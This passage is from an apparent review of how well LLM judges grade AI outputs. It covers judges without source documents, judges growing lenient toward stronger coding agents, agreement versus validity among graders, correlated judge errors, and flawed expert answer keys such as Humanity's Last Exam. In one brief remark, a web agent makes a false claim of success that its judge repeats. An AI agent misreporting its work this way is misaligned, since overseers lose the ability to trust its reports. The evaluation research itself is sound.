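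When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was right, only a weak link remained between knowing an answer and judging it well. The judges were good at approving right answers but bad at rejecting wrong ones. On average, the share of answers each judge approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

This objection doesn't apply to the finance pairs. Each pair contained one right and one wrong response, so the mix was the same whether or not GPT-4o knew the answer. Its kappa still dropped from 0.78 on the questions it knew to 0.30 on those it didn't. So a judge's knowledge does matter, but a developer who switches to a more knowledgeable judge may find it just as lenient as the old one.

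### Facts that a model could hardly have known

The three passages about the second storey contained details that no textbook lists. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a stronger judge can do without such details. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. Each judge decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims from 11 datasets. It saw only the claim in the blind condition and both the claim and the document in the informed condition.

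The three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge instead of the cheapest raised balanced accuracy by at most 0.02, while showing the judge the document raised it by about 0.20. The scores without the document are a little above chance, perhaps because a claim that is true of the world is also more likely to be in the document.

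The same judges also looked for errors in answers that AI assistants had written from retrieved passages, as in the second-storey case. Without the passages, their F1 for finding the text that human annotators had marked as wrong was between 0.185 and 0.217, with Opus the highest. With the passages, it was between 0.336 and 0.476, so even the worst judge did clearly better than the best judge had without them. The gap between the best and worst judges also grew from 0.03 to 0.14, which suggests that a stronger model can be worth its price once it has the source.

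Kumar and colleagues also tried to strengthen the blind judge by adding a program that searched the answer for self-contradictions. Recall fell from 0.65 to 0.30, though false alarms fell too. The wrong answers contradicted their passages but not themselves, so the program had little to find.

If the argument from identical transcripts is right, seeing the source should help a judge most with errors whose evidence lies outside the output. Before scoring anything, the researchers sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence lay. Access to the source raised recall by 0.21 on average when the evidence was wholly outside the output, but lowered it by 0.10 when the evidence was wholly inside. Across the categories, the correlation between the location of the evidence and the change in recall was 0.65. It falls to 0.58 without two sets of translations out of English, where showing the judge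 the original text lowered recall by 7 to 11 points.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges, two of them from one company, are too few to show that no blind judge could do better. A model that had memorised the documents would not really be blind. Having the source also barely helped on some material, such as summaries of long documents, where it raised balanced accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700.

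The researchers wrote down 83 numerical predictions for the study and tested 81. Only 32 met the threshold they had set, though 50 went in the expected direction. They kept the record of these predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check that every prediction came before its result. All three authors work for the company Hosho. The comparison of the three judges is among the study's more reliable results, because it uses labels and scoring methods that came with the datasets. Many of the other results depend on a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

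### How much of the source the judge needs

To test how much of a source a judge needs, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three sentences most relevant to each claim in an answer, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge's recall was 0.908, against 0.927 with the whole source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough for the test to miss its threshold. When the researchers instead removed only those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

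Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall by only 2 to 5 points. Giving it the wrong source did much more harm. When the judge received passages for another question instead of the right ones, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. It also found more of the real errors than it did with no source, because it objected to more of the text.

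Telling the judge what counted as an error also helped. A list of requirements removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer. The list didn't help this judge find more errors, whereas the source did. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for each objection removed another half a false alarm per answer and barely reduced recall.

A reference answer is a riskier substitute for the source. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 with no extra material, 0.552 with a correct reference summary, 0.769 with the article, and 0.618 with both. Adding the reference to the article raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%, probably because two good summaries of an article select different facts, so the judge flags a true sentence that the reference omits. On factual questions with one right answer, the judge scored higher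 with the reference alone (0.919) than with the source material (0.852). This fits the finance results, where the experts had designed each question to have an unambiguous answer. A developer can tell fairly easily which kind of task they have by asking whether a different answer could also be correct.

In one test, even the user's question made a blind judge worse. It flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question and 20% when it was given only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark any other answer wrong. If so, this is the same fault GPT-4o showed when it used its own mistakes as a reference. But the prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

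A judge that has the source doesn't always need to be a large model. One checker used a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. On answers based on retrieved passages or data, it found about as many errors as Gemini, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely better than chance, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

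### When a system acts on the objections

Many developers send a judge's objections back to the system, which then revises its work. An uninformed judge can then introduce errors as well as miss them. Kumar and colleagues tested this arrangement on 1,080 responses to instructions containing a total of 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. Before revision, the responses satisfied 84% of the requirements. The table shows the share they satisfied after one round of revision.

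| What the system received before revising | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|
| Objections from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Objections from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| A correct list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the system followed the blind judge's advice, it fixed 90 requirements it had failed and broke 331 it had satisfied. When it revised on its own, it fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 responses, successive rounds of blind feedback lowered the share of requirements satisfied from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

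The researchers also tried a more realistic judge that saw what the user wanted but not the detailed requirements, as if the developer had put those in private instructions to the system. On the subset, this judge's feedback still lowered the share by 8 points, while telling the system to revise without any feedback raised it by about 6. On factual questions, the system also did slightly worse after feedback from a judge that saw the question but not the source material. It did slightly worse after a bare instruction to revise too, so the judge's objections may not have been the cause.

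The choice of judge mattered again once the judges had the relevant information. With the source material, feedback from Gemini improved answers to factual questions by 1 point, which is within the margin of error, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved them by 16 points. On arithmetic problems, informed feedback from Gemini lowered results by 2 points, also within the margin of error, while informed feedback from Haiku raised them by 6. Without the information, feedback from either judge made results worse or produced no measurable improvement on each of the three kinds of task.

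### Failures by stronger agents

A judge also has to keep up with the systems it grades. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) examined 35 public sets of solutions to SWE-bench Verified coding problems. All came from the same simple agent program, mostly running on different models. Three LLM judges graded the solutions to 250 problems, and Li compared their verdicts with the projects' test results.

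The judges passed failed solutions more often when the agent was more capable, even when Li compared failed solutions to the same problem. A later check with eight versions of another coding agent found the same pattern on the same problems, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's capability and the judges' false passes. A weak agent's failed code may be visibly broken, while a strong agent's is more likely to look finished and go wrong in a case that only someone who knows the project or runs the code would notice. Lay raters of machine translation had similar difficulty once the systems began to write fluently.

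But the tests are imperfect. Some fail valid solutions because they check for a detail that wasn't in the problem statement. When a strong agent fails such a test, its solution may well be correct, in which case the judge was right to pass it. If this happens more often with stronger agents, faults in the tests explain some of the trend. People have not yet reviewed the disputed solutions. The judges also stayed the same while the agents improved, as would happen at a company that doesn't update its judge for a year. A company that upgraded both might not see the trend.

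Li shows why the trend matters to a company deciding whether to release a new version. Suppose that the old version succeeds on 50% of tasks and the new one on 55%. The judge passes 90% of the good solutions from either version, but it passes 30% of the old version's failures and 45% of the new one's. The judged success rates are

old: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60

new: 0.90 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.70

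so an improvement of 5 points looks like one of 10. The formula from Collot and colleagues, in which a judge always shrinks the gap between two systems, assumes that its error rates are the same for both.

Correcting the new score with the judge's error rates on the old version makes the comparison less accurate. In this example, the corrected score is (0.6975 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 0.66, so the improvement appears to be 16 points. The error grows because the correction divides the judge's extra leniency by a number smaller than 1. On the real coding data, the same correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though the 19.5 figure is unstable because the correction also magnifies sampling noise.

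These errors changed some conclusions. Li compared 20 pairs of versions with each of three judges, making 60 comparisons. In 32 of them, the judge's errors measurably depended on the version. In eight, the judge's verdicts established an improvement that the tests could not. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored. The judge may have been right to penalise the habit if it broke the company's policy.

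Li randomized whether judges also saw the agent's closing message, expecting it to make them more lenient, but it made no detectable difference. In the study by Lù and colleagues, the judge of web agents had repeated an agent's false claim, so Li's result is mildly reassuring, though coding and web tasks may differ.

### Choosing between research proposals

Sometimes nobody has the missing fact, as when even an experienced researcher can only guess whether a proposed project will be fruitful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make these guesses as researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

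At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of this disagreement came from misreading a proposal. Preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion matched those of colleagues outside it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would match 77% of these.

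The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, none clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the models means little. But the gap between the best model and the researchers is probably real.

More computation helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve with effort on both versions of the test. Being newer or better at other tasks didn't reliably help, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance.

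Some of the failures seem to come from applying the wrong standard more than from lacking knowledge. Each proposal answered a motivating question. The researchers' rubric told graders not to dwell on how well it did so, but the models, which had the same rubric, dwelt on it anyway. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that some of the gap could close without the models getting better at judging research.

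The comparison also favoured the researchers, because only they could talk to a colleague and change their minds. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. A score of 60% means that the model often disagreed with ten people who work in the same small field, but it doesn't show who was right, because nobody carried out the proposed projects.

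*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a very different result on a related skill. In its tasks, the model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human expert with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The computing-time estimate is rough, and the expert could have needed anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times as much as the model.

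*TasteVal* doesn't involve grading anyone else's work, and it used a newer Claude model than *TASTE* did, so the two results are only loosely comparable. But the models in *TASTE* had to judge the text they were given, while Opus 5.5 could run an experiment when it didn't know something. A judge of the airline's agent could similarly fill gaps in its knowledge if the developer let it query the reservation system. The fare class missing from the transcript would then no longer matter, provided the judge knew to look it up.

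## What agreement between graders shows

In *TASTE*, the only available standard was the researchers' own opinions, and many of the studies described so far have the same limitation. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs only two sets of verdicts, and developers often take high agreement as a sign that a grader is accurate.

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable grader therefore gives the same verdict each time, while a valid one gives the right verdict. Im uses this distinction to interpret the results of a judge that repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but passed nearly every conversation. A second grader doesn't help much if it lacks the same fact as the first.

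### Three graders and a missing record

Suppose the airline's agent handles 100 requests and gets 30 of them wrong. Ten of the failures are obvious, such as a reply about the wrong flight. Only a grader with operational context can spot the other 20, because the agent's actions look fine until someone compares them with the reservation records.

Graders A and B see only the transcripts. Each flags nine of the ten surface failures, eight of them the same, and neither flags anything else. They therefore both flag 8 outputs, both pass 90, and disagree on 2, so they agree 98% of the time. Since each flags 9% of the outputs,

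chance agreement = 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836

kappa = (0.98 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.88

By most conventions this is excellent agreement. But each grader has found only 9 of the 30 failures, a recall of 30%.

Grader C also has the reservation records. C flags 27 real failures, including eight of the nine that A flagged, and no good outputs. A and C both flag 8 outputs and both pass 72, so they agree 80% of the time, and

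chance agreement = 0.09 × 0.27 + 0.91 × 0.73 = 0.689

kappa = (0.80 − 0.689) / (1 − 0.689) = 0.36

C's recall is 90%. If C also shares eight flags with B, the average kappa across the three pairs is 0.53. A manager who dropped C for disagreeing most with the others would raise kappa to 0.88 but lose the only grader who can find most of the failures.

A majority vote wouldn't help either, because only C can flag any of the 20 hidden failures. The panel would catch at most 10 of the 30 failures. If one flag were enough to fail an output, the panel would catch at least 28, but that rule works so well here only because none of these graders raises false alarms. The four-vote veto that Jain and colleagues tried on feedback to students brought a smaller gain, though it still let through 95.5% of the valid feedback.

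A and B's kappa is high because a failure that neither can see counts as an agreement. Suppose the airline changed its policy to allow all 20 hidden cases. A and B would give the same verdicts as before, and their kappa would still be 0.88, but their recall would rise from 30% to 90%.

Unlike agreement, opposite verdicts on the same output prove that at least one grader is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. A and B disagree twice, so they must have made at least two mistakes between them, but they actually made 42.

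But disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong. Suppose a grader D flags 19 good outputs and eight of the failures that A flagged.

| Grader | What it flags | Agreement with A | Kappa with A | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 surface failures | 98% | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| C | 27 failures, most of them hidden | 80% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
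| D | 8 surface failures and 19 good outputs | 80% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

C, the best grader, and D, the useless one, agree with A equally often. A developer who keeps every grader that disagrees with A will therefore keep both, and will need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Panels that agree among themselves

Two groups of graders can each be consistent and still measure different things. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed the scores that three experts and five crowd workers had given 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One crowd worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were responding to something in common. But their average scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.07 at most).

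An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. A developer might therefore have adopted or rejected this judge depending on which group they checked it against. Using larger models as the judge raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowd near zero.

The summaries came from 16 different systems. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd workers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The crowd workers' scores were therefore no use for comparing the systems, however reliable they were. The experts could still have been wrong. They scored in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, which probably raised their agreement. Narayanan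 does not identify why the groups differed.

LLM judges often share mistakes too. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

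A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people had split, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible. Still, the difficulty of the pairs explained only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

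Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three law students and three LLM judges to grade a model's reasoning about human-rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale), but their scores followed the students' consensus only weakly. The researchers conclude that the LLM judges were reliable but not valid. That may be so, but the students agreed so little with one another that their consensus is a poor standard for validity.

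In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge agreed with experts about as closely as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.77, and the experts' own ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. A judge that agrees this closely can stand in for another such expert, but it may also have the same gaps in its knowledge.

### A pitch to investors

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that much of the agreement among leading LLM judges comes from a shared preference for polished writing. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade 32 models' responses to 100 writing tasks. Each judge graded every response at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 gradings.

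The paper's main example is a pitch to investors for an education start-up in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, praising its formatting, professional tone and growth figures. According to the paper, the company planned to sell after-school tutoring to schoolchildren, and none of the judges noticed that China had banned this business in 2021.

The judges then graded the pitch again using a longer procedure. Each one wrote down background knowledge about the field, listed biases that might affect its grading, wrote its own rubric, and scored the pitch against that rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini still gave 9.9. Claude and GPT-5.1 both pointed out that the pitch ignored the 2021 policy and that its financial figures didn't add up.

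This resembles the case of A and B, except that Claude and GPT-5.1 evidently knew about the policy but hadn't used that knowledge. However, an appendix to the paper makes the example less striking. There, the judges describe the company as a vocational education business, and Claude objects that the pitch never explains how the policy affects the company. An investor would want that explanation, but leaving it out is a smaller fault than proposing an illegal business.

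The longer procedure usually lowered agreement. The average correlation between the judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's responses and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. But agreement rose by 0.22 in education and by 0.27 in academic writing. Song and colleagues suggest that these two fields have settled standards, which the judges all recall, while in literature recalling more about the genre brings out real differences of taste. Agreement on literature fell by only 0.06, however, so it can't account for much of the overall drop. A correlation across all tasks can fall more than the correlations within each field, but the difference between the small drop in literature and the larger overall drop makes the explanation harder to assess.

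A bigger problem is that the procedure changed the judges' checklists as well as their knowledge. All three judges used the same checklist at first, but each used its own afterwards. Two judges who mark a horror story against different checklists will probably disagree more, even if neither has recalled anything new.

In a follow-up by Song and colleagues, the average correlations for the two models were 0.22 and 0.25 when each judge wrote its own rubric. They rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them. That is close to the original 0.64 and 0.67, so separate rubrics may explain most of the drop. The size of the effect is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.43 and 0.53, much higher than 0.22 and 0.25, for what appears to be the same procedure without shared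 headings. An experiment that kept the rubric fixed and varied only whether the judges recalled their knowledge would give a clearer answer.

The study also can't show which scores were better, because it has no correct scores to compare them with, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Individual cases can still be persuasive. In one creative-writing task, Claude gave a response 3.0 because it was an outline and the user had asked for a story, while Gemini gave it 9.7. Anyone can check that by reading the response. In another case, all three judges scored a financial report between 4.5 and 4.7 after noticing that it contained invented overseas sales figures. This agreement is much better evidence than their agreement about the pitch's tone, because all three cited the same fault and a reader can look for the figures in the source.

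### Giving every grader the same context

Other researchers have found that context raises agreement. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied questions too vague to have one best answer. Whether coffee is good for you, for instance, depends on whether you have high blood pressure. For each question, language models wrote about nine follow-up questions on average, with answers describing an imaginary user. Graders then chose between two models' answers to the original question.

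In the simplest comparison, the answers stayed the same and only the graders saw the context. The table shows agreement, the share of graders who chose the most popular verdict, excluding ties.

| Models compared | People, without context | People, with context | LLM judges, without context | LLM judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
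| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Context raised agreement by 3 to 5 points among people and by 8 to 11 points among the LLM judges. When the models that wrote the answers also had the context, agreement rose by 3, 5 and 9 points among people and by 3 to 11 points among the judges. All the judges' gains were statistically significant, but the 9-point gain was the only significant one among people.

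Graders without context may hardly have agreed more than they would by chance. Three people who each tossed a coin between two answers would score 75% on this measure on average, because at least two of them must always agree. Five people, the number of judges used here, would score 69%. Allowing ties lowers these baselines somewhat.

Context also changed which answers the model judges preferred. They favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but favoured GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when they saw the same answers with context. People preferred Gemini's answers with or without context. For both people and models, the share of reasons that concerned style fell by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points when context was provided.

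Some of the gain in agreement among people may come from the procedure, because those who saw the context also had to mark whether each answer met each of the user's needs before choosing. Unlike the missing reservation record, the context describes what an imaginary user wants, so nobody could use it to show that a verdict had been wrong. The study shows that stated needs make graders more consistent, and it's reasonable to think that they also make the verdicts more useful to a person with those needs.

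These results may be compatible with those of Song and colleagues. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that graders who receive the same context share a standard and no longer have to guess what a good answer would be, while graders who each turn their own knowledge into criteria end up with different standards. This would also explain why agreement rose in education and academic writing, where judges who recall the rules separately are likely to recall the same ones. Researchers could test this by giving one group of judges a shared page of background knowledge and asking another group to recall their own. Both groups would use the same rubric to grade outputs whose failures are already known.

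One earlier result shows that the explanation is at best incomplete, because graders given the same document won't share a standard if only one of them applies it. The policies that Im supplied barely changed GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts but made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter. On the 108 conversations in which the agent had either made a wrong decision or done everything right, the number of flags from each judge implies that the two agreed on at least 56 without the policy and on at most 24 with it.

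### Averages over easy and hard cases

A single agreement figure also doesn't show where graders agree. The judges in Song and colleagues' study ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. The models ranged from barely able to follow instructions to very capable, so the judges could rank them correctly while disagreeing about many of the responses.

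A study by He and colleagues found a similar problem in human ratings of commit messages, which are programmers' short descriptions of changes to their code. Six people rated 400 messages from 0 to 4 on how well each described what had changed and why. Overall agreement was moderate, at 0.57 for "what" and 0.69 for "why" on a chance-corrected scale. But on 45% of the messages for "what" and 50% for "why", the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, and agreement on those messages was only 0.24 and 0.40. All six gave the same rating to 8.5% of the messages for "what" and 21% for "why".

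Researchers usually combine such ratings into one label, like the median, and test the judge against it. On the disputed "why" ratings, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. As in *ClawTrack*, this comparison favours the judge, because a combined rating is easier to agree with than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant.

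Selecting the disputed items creates a second distortion. If researchers select items on which certain raters disagreed, those raters will show low agreement on them, and any rater whose ratings weren't used in the selection will look good by comparison. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters by 0.43. In a test of this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two raters' ratings to select the disputed items. The human "beat" the others by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was only 0.26 and 0.30 respectively.

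The definition of agreement can matter as much as the choice of items. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

He and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's scores, reporting results separately for agreed and disputed items, and keeping people in charge of the disputed ones. They also propose a summary score that gives disputed items less weight. The disputed "why" ratings are half of the total but get only 17% of the weight. Giving disputed items less weight is sensible if people disagree because of taste or carelessness. It would do harm with the three graders, because the disputed outputs are mostly the hidden failures that only C can see, and a benchmark that gave them little weight would make A look like an excellent judge.

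### Reading a disagreement

The studies above suggest that the first step in interpreting a disagreement between graders is to record what each grader saw, including the documents, the rubric and the state of the system, and what the software cut. Im's first set of verdicts, for example, came from judges that saw only shortened transcripts. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a grader ignored a booking date or was never shown it.

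The next step is to count the disagreements in each direction. A and C disagree on 20 outputs, and C flags a failure in 19 of them. If the two were equally strict and made mistakes at random, a split of 19 to 1 or worse would happen about once in 25,000 times. A lopsided split points to a systematic cause, such as a missing fact or a stricter standard, while an even one suggests carelessness or unclear wording in the rubric.

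*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared four LLM judges with three doctors, one of them the author, on whether 50 AI replies responded appropriately to patients' messages that had lost half their text. Measured against the doctors' majority verdict, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. The other three judges were too lenient 16, 12 and 10 times, and too strict 3, 3 and 4 times, respectively. The stricter of the two independent doctors accepted only 74% of the replies that all four judges passed. But the direction of the errors depended partly on which doctor the judges were compared with. Measured against the more lenient one, Grok 4.3 was too lenient 5 times and too strict 7 times. The judges and doctors had seen the same material, so their disagreements probably reflect different standards of caution more than a document the judges lacked.

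To test whether a missing fact caused the disagreement, the team can give that fact to the less informed grader and ask for a new verdict. The team could show A the reservation records for the 19 outputs that only C flagged, mixed with records for some outputs that both had passed. If A now flags most of the 19 and few of the others, the missing records explain the disagreement. If A flags nearly everything, the new material has only made A stricter, as the policy did with Sol. The team can also ask A to reconsider a few outputs without new information, because some graders change their minds whenever someone asks again.

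If A's verdicts stay the same, A may not understand how the record bears on the case, A and C may be applying different standards, or the dissenter may be wrong. The test would help expose grader D this way, because no record would give A a reason to fail D's 19 good outputs.

Someone then has to decide the remaining cases on the evidence, not by counting votes or by seniority. Each grader should name the rule and the fact behind the verdict, such as the line of the policy that forbids the cancellation and the ticket's fare class, so that a third person can check them without knowing who gave which verdict. If the graders agree on the facts but still disagree on the verdict, the organisation has to choose a standard and write it into the rubric. Until then, it makes more sense to report these cases separately than to count them as errors by either grader.

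This procedure can't find failures that every grader misses, because they produce no disagreement to investigate. If the airline had employed only A and B, it would have investigated two disputes and missed 20 failures among the 90 outputs that both had passed. So someone with access to the reservation records would also need to check a random sample of the outputs that every grader passed. In this example, a sample of ten would contain at least one of the 20 failures 93% of the time.

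## How far informed experts can serve as the standard

In the airline example, whoever checks the passed outputs against the reservation records makes the final judgement. Most comparisons of informed and uninformed graders rely on such a person, usually an expert, whose verdicts count as the truth. But experts sometimes grade work before anyone knows how it turned out, and their answer keys contain mistakes. Something they have heard may bias them, and they may reject work only because they would have done it differently.

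### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts' scores for research ideas hold up once someone has carried out the research. They used ideas from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models. People wrote some of the proposals, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others.

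Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

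| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas led by 0.8 points overall before the experiments and trailed by 0.6 afterwards, although with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. An idea's first score also predicted its second poorly. The AI ideas that had most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second group less.

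The first group of reviewers often had to assume that a method would work, and one called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". The second group could see whether it had worked, and also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy use of computing power, which the first group had rarely mentioned.

The reviewers changed for both kinds of idea, so that change doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, against 113 for the others), but the reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The second scores are still opinions, but they come from reviewers who had seen the projects' results.

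An LLM judge tested against the first reviewers would have been marked correct for preferring the AI ideas. The same could have happened in *TASTE*, where the researchers scored proposals that nobody had carried out.

The remedy is to find out what happened in a random sample of cases and correct the experts' verdicts where the results contradict them. This is often easier for an agent's work than for research, because a team can run a code change or see within weeks whether a refund led to a dispute. The sample has to include work the experts rejected, or nobody will learn which rejections were mistakes. When waiting for results isn't practical, the team can use experts' scores as the standard only for things they can already check, such as whether a proposal includes a comparison with the existing method, and treat their other scores as forecasts.

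### Errors in the answer key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions, with answers, collected from experts in many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers later did their own check and put the figure at 18%. For the exam as a whole, Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers.

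Time pressure is one likely cause of the errors, because reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Another is that the exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose that experts draft 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. If the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, only 190 of those stay in the exam. The models will rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions stay too, and the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Specialists' errors are similarly overrepresented when a company tests its judge on past disagreements between the judge and the specialists.

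*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts weighed the evidence. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 were accepted as written. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and an in-house expert settled the final version. Another 1,143 questions were accepted after this correction. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain", each with a note on the expertise needed to resolve it.

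One faulty question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second decides how much of the draft to accept. Test-takers had to give the share the second model would accept if both were the same model. The answer key listed less than 100%, on the grounds that computer hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. But the question was about the theory, in which the answer is exactly 100%.

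Correcting the questions raised seven models' scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The order of the models stayed the same, except that the corrections broke one tie. However, the models' own attempts helped the experts find and repair faulty questions, so some corrections may lean towards the answers that models tend to give. All the researchers work for Alibaba, which also makes two of the models they tested.

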